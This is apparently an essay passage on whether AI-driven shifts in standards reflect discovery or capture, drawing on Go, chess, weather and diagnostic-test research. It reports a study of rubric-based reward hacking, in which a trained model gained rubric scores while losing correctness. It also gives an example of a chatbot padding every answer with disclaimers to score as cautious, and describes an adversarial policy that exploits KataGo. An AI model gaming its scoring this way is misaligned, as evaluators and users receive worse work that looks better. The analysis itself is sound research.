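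Philosophers similarly disagree about where their own subject belongs. A logician can show that a conclusion doesn't follow, and a physicist can refute a premise about time. Those who think such results decide most philosophical questions will place philosophy with mathematics, while those who think the serious disputes are about which premises to accept will leave it with poetry. Teaching belongs in its row only as long as people agree on what pupils should be able to do, because test results years later won't settle a disagreement about that.

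### Sorting aspects instead of practices

Much of the disagreement eases once we stop sorting whole practices, because the same practice can have a check outside its own judgement in one case and lack it in the next. In boxing, a fighter who cannot get up within ten seconds has lost, whatever anyone thinks of his style. But in an example of Dworkin's that Shiner discusses, the referee must award a round to the more aggressive fighter, and that takes judgement.

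It is therefore more useful to look for a check on the aspect of the work whose standard has changed than on the practice as a whole. Fiction has some checkable aspects, such as the continuity of the plot. If AI had made editors stricter about continuity errors, they could count the errors to see whether published stories had fewer. That count wouldn't show whether their new taste for smooth endings was an improvement. A well-known check on one aspect of a practice is also easy to mistake for a check on the others. Proof assistants, which are programs that verify every step of a formal proof, can confirm that a theorem is true. But they would accept both long, computational proofs and short, conceptual ones, so if mathematicians came to prefer the long ones, the programs couldn't show whether that preference was an improvement.

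### When a check can settle the question

A check on the right aspect must also meet five conditions to distinguish discovery from capture. Each condition rules out a familiar kind of failure.

1. It is independent of the AI. A company that grades its model's translations with another copy of the model breaks this condition.
2. It is stable over time. An exam board that makes its papers a little easier every year will report steady progress.
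3. It covers what the practice values. A translation contest that counts wrong words will miss a flat and lifeless voice.
4. It is available soon enough. Chemists synthesised thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, an example from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026).
5. It is hard to satisfy without doing good work. A medical chatbot can earn marks for caution by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

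These conditions differ from the ones that make a check useful to AI developers. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train an AI on a task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, noise is low, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. Wei calls the first property "objective truth" but defines it as agreement, which a thoroughly captured practice would also have. None of the five properties requires the check to cover everything the practice values. A check that is excellent for training may therefore be useless for telling whether a standard has improved.

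A check can also be too slow to be useful for training AI but still able to settle a dispute within a practice. Wei's example of a task that is harder to verify than to propose is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can suggest it in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. The result of a long trial would still settle an argument among nutritionists.

Practitioners can sometimes meet one condition only by weakening another. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) notes that clinical trials take years and asks whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by removing the barriers to testing in computer simulations. Faster testing would help with the fourth condition. But if an AI designs the drug and a similar AI built the simulation, the two may share errors, which would make the check less independent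 than a trial with patients.

### The pull toward the checkable

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), is that an AI can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and get a score for each. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. AI has made rapid progress on verifiable tasks, but in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

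Developers are trying to close this gap with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes how they extend training to questions with no single right answer. A rubric makes open-ended work easier to score, but it is not an outside check, because its criteria are someone's judgement written down in advance. If people changed their minds about what good work is, they would write a different rubric.

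Training an AI on a rubric can shift its work toward whatever is easiest to list. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to train a small language model on medical questions. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when judging overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

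Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' make-up may explain this. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could be bloated or subtly false. Their evidence for this is a correlation, and the judges who worked without the rubric were also AI models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both could be right, since a judge's random mistakes may cancel out over thousands of answers, while a missing penalty pushes every answer in the same direction.

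So far, only the AI has changed. The practice's standards could change too if people came to give more weight to what the AI does well. Suppose editors score translations out of ten for accuracy, which they can partly check, and for voice, which they can't.

| | Accuracy | Voice | Equal weights | Accuracy 60%, voice 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| AI system | 9.5 | 5 | 7.25 | 7.7 |

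A modest change in the weights reverses the ranking, although nobody has changed their opinion of either translation's accuracy or voice. The change is capture if the editors gave accuracy more weight because accurate translations had become plentiful, and would have favoured voice had the AI been good at that instead. Rechecking the accuracy scores would not expose the capture, because the scores were always correct. An outside check on one aspect does not protect against a change in how much that aspect counts. But if the editors changed the weights because they realised they used to forgive too many errors, the same change is a discovery.

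Science offers the nearest large-scale comparison. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But batches of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. Hao and colleagues also found that the availability of data mattered far more in drawing AI work to a topic than the topic's earlier impact or funding.

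This resembles the pull but isn't quite an instance of it. A topic with plenty of data may still lack a reliable check, and most of the AI methods in the study came before large language models. The study also measured what scientists work on, not what they admire. The citations don't fill that gap, because they fail the sorting question and so could reflect either better science or a fashion for AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI are also more novel, which makes it harder to argue that AI merely narrows research, although novel work can be better, worse or only different.

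The pull may be weak in some practices, because people might stop prizing a kind of excellence once a machine makes it easy to achieve. Clerks once earned some respect for mental arithmetic, but calculators ended that. Translators might likewise come to take accuracy for granted and compete on voice. The strength of the pull probably depends on who sets the rewards. A publisher who pays by the page and checks only for errors will strengthen it, whereas a reader who already has ten accurate versions of the same novel has good reason to look for something else.

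If a practice does come to favour quick checks, the loss may take a long time to appear. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that some ideas look useless only because the setting where they will matter does not exist yet, so no near-term result can identify them. A practice that favoured quick checks would tend to discard such ideas even as its scores kept rising. It can watch for this by recording how much weight it gives each quality, as well as the scores. Editors could review the same pairs of translations each year and record how many small errors they would accept in exchange for a better voice. If the number falls as AI translations spread, they will know that their priorities have changed and can start asking why.

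## Where results decide: Go, chess and weather forecasting

Professional Go players still try to win, as they did before AlphaGo, and archives hold the moves of professional games from long before 2016. Researchers can therefore ask whether the players' new methods serve that aim better. The result of a game is an outside check, but it is hard to use for this purpose because it shows only which of two players did better that day, not whether both were stronger than their teachers.

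### Seventy-one years of professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, got around this problem by grading moves instead of counting wins. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position they had KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, choose its own move. KataGo then estimated the player's chance of winning after its own move and after the professional's. With both chances in percent, the score is

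quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

If KataGo estimates a 52 percent chance of winning after its own move and 50 percent after the professional's, the professional's move scores 98. The researchers simulated 10,000 game patterns for every move, or 58 billion in all.

After adjusting for differences between players, Shin and colleagues found that the quality of professionals' opening moves, as measured by KataGo, hardly changed from 1950 to 2016. It then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The researchers had expected to see progress before AI as well.

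They also measured novelty. In each game they looked for the first move that made the sequence of play from the first stone different from every earlier game in the collection. That move should come later as the archive grows, because more sequences already have a precedent. After 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

To connect the two findings, Shin and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score. Leaving out the adjustments for player and move number, their equation is

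quality = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × (After × Novel)

"After" is 1 for moves played since the arrival of superhuman programs and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the move that takes a game out of known sequences of moves and 0 for all other moves. The last term applies only when both are 1. The terms for each kind of move add up to the following, in percentage points relative to an ordinary move before AI.

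| | Ordinary moves | Novel moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | −0.608 | −0.608 |
| After AI | 0.598 | 0.505 | −0.093 |

Ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11. Before AI, a novel move gave up 0.61 points of winning chances compared with an ordinary move. Afterwards, it gave up only 0.09. Novel moves are still slightly worse than ordinary ones, so the data do not show that novelty is good in itself.

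The paper's title gives novelty more weight than this table supports. If each game supplies 60 moves and only one is novel, the novel moves account directly for about 3 percent of the total gain. Novelty may also have helped indirectly, since every move after a novel one is played from an unfamiliar position, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

### Did the players just memorise?

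Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had only memorized the programs' moves. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, and found that the quality of the other 60 percent had also risen, by a similar amount. Players who had only memorized the program's moves would not have improved when they played something else.

They also found that quality rose later in the opening, for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so players could rely little on memory. Quality also rose for replies to an opponent who had just made the first departure from KataGo's preferred line. Novelty increased even among new moves that KataGo would not have chosen. The trend in novelty barely changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's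 victory so that a sequence copied from those games would no longer count as new.

These tests make it very unlikely that players were reciting whole sequences, but they are less able to rule out smaller borrowings. A professional can memorise a corner pattern and use it in a new whole-board position, and a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second. Memorisation would not count against improvement anyway, since a good move wins as many games for a player who memorised it as for one who worked it out. Memorisation matters more for the future, because players who understand a move are better placed to notice when it is wrong.

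An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that understanding did play a part. Seeing only an AI's moves seemed to do little for professionals, while seeing its reasoning helped. That fits the timing, since AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol were public from March 2016, but players could not analyse positions with a comparable program of their own until the following year.

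Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date that change to February 2017, when the program Leela became available. They studied 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average professional move left the player's chances of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent. Much of the gain came from avoiding large errors, as players made fewer mistakes of ten points or more and the worst mistake of a game became 4 to 7 points smaller.

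Younger professionals improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues think the young are more open to the programs and better at using them, which is plausible. But capture would produce much the same pattern, because young players would probably also have been faster to pick up a useless fashion from the programs.

### An engine grading its own pupils

Every score so far comes from a Go engine, and professionals train with engines of the same kind. AI judges of prose tend to favour AI prose, and a Go engine may have a similar bias. Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but KataGo wrongly rates one of them half a point higher. Players who study with KataGo will learn to prefer that move, and their scores will rise by half a point without their play improving. Since the measured gain for ordinary moves is only 0.6 points, errors of this size could account for much of it.

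KataGo's estimates also depend on the moves that follow. A sharp move may be excellent only if the player finds all the difficult follow-ups, so a human who copies it but misses one can earn a high score for the move and then lose the game.

There is good evidence that professionals' style has moved towards the engines'. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, meaning how far the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. To find the links, they added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this many times. They gave strong links to areas whose forecasts changed together. Tension is the leading eigenvalue of the resulting matrix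 of links, and it is high when a single move can unsettle many parts of the board.

In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It started to climb after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. Professionals' games now have nearly as much tension as those of the engine Leela Zero. But beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, because beginners leave scattered fights unresolved, and tension is only weakly related to who is ahead. So players have become more like the engines in at least one way that hasn't necessarily made them stronger.

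But human play was already becoming more tense from 2008 to 2015, while the quality scores in Shin and colleagues' data stayed nearly flat. If KataGo gave high scores to any play that resembled an engine's, the scores should have started rising then too. Tension is only one feature of style, and most of the increase came later, but this counts against the idea that the scores measure only resemblance.

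Two other facts support the same conclusion. A Go engine of this type learns by playing against itself and finding out who won, so its training favours moves that win games. That makes it a much better guide to good moves than a program trained on human approval. Choi and colleagues also found that players who made better moves, by the engine's measure, went on to win more games against other humans, which would not happen if the engine's preferences were mere quirks. And recognising a blunder that loses ten points does not depend on subtle differences in taste.

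The improvement is therefore very probably real, but its size is uncertain. An independent measure would help. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compared KataGo with perfect play on a special class of endgame puzzles, for which another program can calculate the exact score and the best moves. A similar solver could grade professional endgames from 1980 and 2020 wherever the positions are simple enough, and it would have no style for the players to imitate. It could not grade openings, where most of the change took place.

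### Why wins between humans are not enough

Without engine analysis, the results of games between humans can't show whether professionals as a group have improved, because each result only compares two players with each other. If all professionals improved equally, the tournament tables would look the same.

Ratings have the same limitation. In the Elo system, which chess players and many Go players use, the expected score of player A against player B is

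1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

where *R* is a player's rating. Someone rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of their games. Add 150 points to both ratings and the forecast is still 64 percent, because only the difference counts. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* notes that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, has a rating of 3,697, against about 3,540 for Lee Sedol in 2016, and attributes the whole difference to training with AI. The numbers cannot bear that weight. Each man earned his rating against the opponents of his own time, and the two sets of opponents may not have been equally strong.

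Games between humans can still settle narrower questions. Organisers could start several hundred games from a position with an early corner invasion and several hundred from a traditional opening, with players of equal strength taking each side equally often. If the invading side won more often than the side that played the traditional opening, the results would show that the new move was better without relying on an engine's evaluation. The players would need time to practise both openings, since most professionals under thirty now know the new one far better.

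Measuring the progress of a whole field requires an opponent whose strength stays the same. A saved copy of a program, run on the same computer with the same time for each move, will be exactly as strong in ten years as it is today. If it wins every game, the results can't show whether human players have improved, so the humans need a handicap. In Go, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the first ordinary move. If today's professionals need three stones to win half their games against the saved copy, and the next generation needs only two, professionals will have become stronger. The kinds of moves the program favors don't affect this measure, because it counts only wins.

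The main danger is that players will practise against that copy and learn its weaknesses. A sensible federation would keep the copy private, as a magazine would keep part of its reference set unpublished.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo won a three-game series against KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap worth a lead of roughly 17 or 18 points. He lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Shin had five hours per game plus a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report by Guancha (观察者网) based on the Korean agency Yonhap. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报).

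Most people in the Go world had expected KataGo to win. It had beaten professionals overwhelmingly in earlier games with a two-stone handicap, according to the Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, which Guancha cites. Lantz reports in *go lives* that another engine, FineArt, wins about 90 percent of its casual online games against professionals at the same handicap, with a minute for each move, though it wins slightly less often against the very best. In more formal two-stone games in 2019, Lee Sedol won one and lost another against HanDol, a Korean program.

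The series gives only limited evidence of Shin's chances. If a player has a chance *p* of winning each game, the chance of winning at least two out of three is *p*²(3 − 2*p*). With *p* at 10 percent, the rate from the casual FineArt games, that is under 3 percent, so it is unlikely that Shin, with five hours to think, was as big an underdog as those games suggested. But he would win such a series more than a fifth of the time if his chance per game was 30 percent, and half the time if it was 50 percent, and three games are too few to tell which is closer to the truth.

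The series provides even less evidence about whether professionals have improved since 2016. No professional of that period played this version of KataGo under these conditions, so there is nothing to compare the result with. We can also infer little about other professionals from one exceptional player. To make the series useful evidence, the organisers would have to keep this version of the program and invite many players over many years.

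Shin explained the match by saying he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to the headline of the Korean news site Edaily's (이데일리) report, *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). Live in the Future quotes him as saying that copying AI moves had "led to heavy fighting and frequent, easy losses". Yet his moves match KataGo's more often than any other professional's do.

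Anyone who starts 17 points ahead should avoid complications, especially against an opponent who calculates better. Shin did so by settling the board early and protecting his lead. The same caution could be wrong in an even game, so this isn't evidence against the new openings. His remarks do support the earlier worry about engine scores, because a move can be best for KataGo and bad for a human who must play the rest of the game himself. If professionals came to admire a move simply because KataGo plays it, they would be using the wrong standard even if winning were all that mattered.

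### Positions that engines misjudge

Sometimes the engine's evaluation is wrong even for play between engines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go. In its best-known attack, it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts have learned to do this without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence, including training on such attacks, and found that newly trained attackers could defeat all of them.

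Professionals rarely build rings of this kind, so the errors probably had little effect on Shin and colleagues' scores. But they do show that a game's result takes precedence over an engine's rating. When KataGo rates its position as nearly won and then loses the stones, people conclude that the rating was wrong. Professionals also have a practical reason to worry about learning from a single family of engines, since players who all learn from it may pick up its blind spots.

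### Four chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

In chess, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people can acquire a program's knowledge. The researchers studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that distinguished the lines it chose from inferior alternatives. They kept a pattern only if it was largely absent from human games and could be taught through examples, which they tested by checking whether the examples helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions.

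Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tackled new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first. They could not have done this by remembering solutions, since the positions were new. The players had learned something general from the program, although the researchers gave them only moves and variations, with no explanation in words.

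One would hope to see this result if AI had made discoveries in chess, but answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so the evidence is circular in the same way as in Go. The grandmasters probably both gained some deeper understanding of chess and got better at predicting AlphaZero. Practice could also explain part of the gain, since there were only four players and no comparison group solved the same puzzles without AlphaZero's lessons. In a larger study, grandmasters who had received the lessons could play out the test positions against grandmasters who hadn't. If the trained players won more often from both sides of the board, the concepts would count as an improvement by the ordinary standard of chess, which is winning games.

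### What winning leaves open

Even if everyone agreed that professionals now play stronger Go, some players would still say that the game had become worse. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, told *MIT Technology Review* that he had learned Go as an art. Live in the Future quotes him as saying, "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

Part of his complaint is the factual claim that games have become more alike. Cerioli and colleagues cite research in which exposure to AI in board games led players to converge on fewer patterns, and other research showing that professional openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo and then settled down. According to Live in the Future, the first 50 moves of a professional game are now often the ones AI recommends. These findings can be consistent with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because that study compared exact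 sequences of moves with those in past games. If players all use the same handful of corner patterns but combine them in a different order each time, every game will count as new, though a spectator may still feel that she has seen it before.

The rest of the complaint is about what Go is for. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes a debate over creativity now that professionals, who once developed personal styles, train by replicating the program's suggestions. Win rates cannot settle that debate because they don't measure style. For someone who thinks the point of Go is to express a way of seeing the board, a stronger player with no style of his own has lost something.

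Lee may also be wrong, since players before 2016 VERY often copied their teachers and the champions of the day too. The taboo on the early corner invasion shows that a whole profession could copy a mistake for a long time. A player freed from such taboos may have more room for personal style. Whether or not Lee is right, a professional who says "the new Go is better" should be able to explain in what respect.

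### Storms, rain and the choice of score

Weather forecasting looks like an even clearer case than Go, because a hurricane's path doesn't depend on any forecaster's opinion or any program's style. Meteorologists score a track forecast by measuring the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. By that measure, AI forecasts have improved a great deal. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (September 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in the 2026 season through September 6, by up to 30 percent five days ahead. Its forecasts of storm strength were roughly as good as the official ones.

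A forecaster who trusts the model's hurricane tracks more than those of older methods is responding to a discovery rather than to a change in her taste. But most of a weather forecast is a map of rain, wind and temperature over thousands of places, and people have to choose a formula for combining all the errors on the map into a single score.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 100 millimetres of rain on town A or town B, and will leave the other dry. A sharp forecast predicts 100 millimetres in A and none in B. A smooth forecast predicts 50 in each. Mean squared error, the usual formula, averages the squared errors at the two towns. If the rain falls on A, the sharp forecast scores a perfect 0. If it falls on B, the forecast is off by 100 in both towns and scores 10,000, so its long-run average is 5,000. The smooth forecast is off by 50 in both towns either way, so it always scores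 2,500.

| | Sharp forecast | Smooth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Mean absolute error, in millimetres (lower is better) | 50 | 50 |
| Share of floods forecast in the right town | 50% | 0% |

All three rows use the same storms and rain gauges. The smooth forecast has half the squared error of the sharp one, although it describes weather that will never happen. The two forecasts tie on absolute error. If the towns close their roads whenever a forecast exceeds 80 millimetres, only the sharp forecast can protect anyone, though it causes a false alarm whenever it predicts the storm for the wrong town.

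Expected squared error is always lowest for the average of the possible outcomes, so a forecaster who wants a good score should blur the map whenever she is unsure. Even if she is 75 percent confident that the rain will hit A, predicting 75 millimetres there and 25 in B gives an average squared error of 1,875, while putting all the rain in A gives 2,500.

In *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledged that training DeepMind's GraphCast model to minimise squared error encourages blurred forecasts when the weather is uncertain. Blurring does less harm to a storm's predicted path than to its predicted strength, because the storm's centre can still be in the right place when its strongest winds have disappeared from the forecast. Accurate predictions of a storm's path are therefore poor evidence of accurate wind speeds,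 and forecasters have to score the two separately.

Weather forecasting has one of the best outside checks there is, but the choice of score can still allow capture. If weather services ranked models by squared error, bought the winners and trained new staff on their maps, forecasters might in time come to see a sharp band of heavy rain as a sign of overconfidence. Excellent scores would support that view, but towns would flood without warning. The rain gauges would meet all five conditions for a check, but the score built on them would cover too little of what people want from a forecast.

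Forecasters can avoid much of this by asking for a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of a single map. In the example, a good ensemble would show 100 millimetres in A on half of its maps and 100 in B on the other half. Each map is sharp, and together they give the right odds. DeepMind and others have built AI models that work this way, and some scoring methods reward forecasters for giving honest probabilities. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to predict one flood. A weather service would do well to settle that with the towns before it compares the old model with the new one, while nobody knows which model the decision will favour.

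## Where the old standard was itself the measure: lessons from medical tests

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a doctor who diagnoses heart disease in a living patient often has only another test to check the diagnosis against. Doctors call the best available test, or combination of tests, for a disease its *reference standard* or gold standard. Long before AI, medical researchers found the flaw in the obvious way to assess a new test, which is to give the same patients both the new test and the reference standard and count how often the results match.

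### Why the accepted test always wins

Suppose 1,000 patients take both tests, with these invented results.

| | Old test positive | Old test negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 80 | 20 |
| New test negative | 10 | 890 |

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease that it clears. If we treat the old test's results as correct, 90 patients have the disease and the new test flags 80 of them. Its sensitivity is 80/90, or 89 percent, and its specificity is 890/910, or 98 percent. The old test scores 100 percent on both by definition. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that researchers who assume a perfect reference standard attribute every disagreement to an error in the new test. A new test can therefore at best match the old one's score, and only by agreeing with it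 on every patient.

If hospitals had adopted the new test first, the old test would have had a measured sensitivity of 80 percent (80/100) in the same 1,000 patients. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that a new test will agree poorly with an inferior one, but that an inaccurate new test will also agree poorly with a good one. No statistical method can distinguish these cases using only the table. Likewise, when old and new judges of fiction disagree about a story, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

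Scoring against the old standard can also make a new test look better than it is, if the new test repeats the old one's mistakes. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI programs that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the researchers scored the program against a person's reading of the same image, or did not make clear what they scored it against. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27 percent of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. A program that reproduced the readers' judgements could therefore have a reported sensitivity of 90 percent but, by Alkhattab and Bokhary's calculation, find about 26 percent of the disease.

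One commercial family of dental programs scored 92.3 percent when the reference was people reading the same X-rays. In another study, which used three-dimensional scans as the reference, it scored 47.9 percent and clinicians scored 65.3 percent. The two studies also differed in their patients and size, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole drop. Still, in most of the 44 studies, a program that found what the readers missed would have been marked wrong for it. The problem extends well beyond dentistry. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* covers 318 studies in which a panel of experts decided who was ill, and 97 of them tested software such as AI.

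### An umpire for the disagreements

*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) proposes a way around the problem. Its first principle is to examine the cases in which the two tests disagree. The second is to settle those cases with an *umpire test*, which may be imperfect but must distinguish people with the disease from people without it, and must not favour either test. The third is that the umpire can be a consequence of the disease, such as what happens to patients later or whether they respond to treatment. A cause can also be the umpire. If a new test for food poisoning flags people whom the old test clears, it helps to know whether they ate at the suspected restaurant.

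Suppose researchers follow the 1,000 patients for several years, with no treatment based on either test, and count those who become ill.

| Result | Patients | Later ill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Only the new test positive | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Only the old test positive | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Both tests negative | 890 | 9 | 1% |

Judged against the old test, the new one had made 30 errors. But six of the 20 people with "false alarms" became ill, and nine of the ten patients it had "missed" stayed well. The new test flagged 46 of the 56 people who became ill (82 percent), and the old test flagged 41 (73 percent). Both tests caught the same 40 patients and missed the same nine, so the whole difference comes from the cases where they disagreed. Among those, the new test caught six people who became ill and the old test caught one. Glasziou and colleagues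 therefore concentrate on the disagreements. The patients on whom the tests agree are still useful for checking the umpire. Here, illness was 50 times as common when both tests were positive as when both were negative, so the umpire clearly distinguishes the two groups.

The new test alone also flagged 14 people who stayed well, while the old test alone flagged nine. Whether five more catches are worth five more false alarms depends on what treatment does to people. The tests disagreed on only 30 people, and if both groups had the same underlying risk, chance alone would favour the new test at least this strongly about 23 percent of the time. A hospital should want a much larger study before it changes its standard.

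A little algebra shows why an imperfect umpire is good enough. Let *p* be the share of a group that really has the disease. Suppose that a share *s* of people with the disease later become ill, and a smaller share *f* of people without it. The share of the group that becomes ill is then

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and the gap between the patients flagged only by the new test and those flagged only by the old test is

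(*p*(new) − *p*(old)) × (*s* − *f*)

If 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second have the disease, and *s* is 50 percent and *f* is 1 percent, the real gap is 40 points but the umpire's results show a gap of about 20. The gap shrinks but doesn't reverse, as long as the umpire is fair, meaning that *s* and *f* are the same in both groups.

In an ordinary clinic they may not be the same. Doctors treat the patients whom the accepted test flags, so the ten patients whom only the old test flagged might stay well because the old test was right and they got the right drug. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial that avoids this. Everyone takes both tests, and the researchers follow only the people whose results disagree, randomly assigning each to be treated according to one test or the other. They then compare the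 patients' health to see which test was the better guide.

Doctors use stress tests and images of the arteries to check whether patients with stable coronary artery disease have poor blood flow to the heart under stress. A newer blood test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. *Why We Might Not Need to Stress About Ruling Out Inducible Myocardial* (2020), an editorial in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, compared how well troponin and the older tests predicted death. Death rates differed more between patients with high and low troponin than between patients with good and poor blood flow, so troponin may predict prognosis better. Some of that advantage may come from the grouping, because the editorial compared four levels of troponin with only two results of the older tests, and the top and bottom of four groups contain more extreme patients than two groups do.

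Cardiologists could object that the umpire measures something different, because the older tests were meant to detect poor blood flow, not to predict death. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) has a good answer. Most diagnoses are shorthand for similar disease processes that lead to similar outcomes, so a test that predicts the outcomes better has some claim to redefine the diagnosis. But the claim depends on doctors caring more about the outcomes than about the disease process, and they have to defend that choice openly.

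### Correct diagnoses that help nobody

We can now change one number in the follow-up table, so that none of the 20 patients whom only the new test flagged becomes ill over the following years, without treatment. A pathologist had examined their tissue and found abnormal cells in 18 of them, which seemed to be strong evidence for the new test. Of the 50 people who did become ill, the new test flagged 40 and the old test flagged 41.

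Paul Glasziou, Rachelle Buchbinder and colleagues, quoted in PCHSS's *Diagnosing Overdiagnosis*, define overdiagnosis as "a technically correct diagnosis that does not improve health outcomes". In a 2019 commentary, they ask whether using highly sensitive troponin tests to diagnose heart attacks leads to overdiagnosis. The same blood test may therefore be a discovery when doctors use it to predict deaths among stable patients, but a source of overdiagnosis in an emergency department.

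Overdiagnosis is hard to notice because it improves the clinic's figures. With the old test, 49 of the 90 patients who tested positive stayed well (54 percent), and with the new test, 60 of 100 did. The clinic could report better outcomes even though no one's health had changed.

An AI program that is very good at finding tiny abnormalities could produce capture in this way. If doctors began to count those abnormalities as disease because the program found so many of them, biopsies would confirm that they were there but couldn't show that they mattered. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* therefore advises reviewers to compare the risk from the disease with the harms of treatment. The extra patients found by a more sensitive test may have milder disease than those in earlier treatment trials, so doctors may need a new trial to learn whether treatment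 helps them.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

The umpire test is easy to confuse with *discrepant analysis*, in which researchers recheck the disagreements, correct the table and calculate the new test's accuracy from the corrected figures. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a gold standard, reports that methodologists usually advise against this method because it produces biased estimates.

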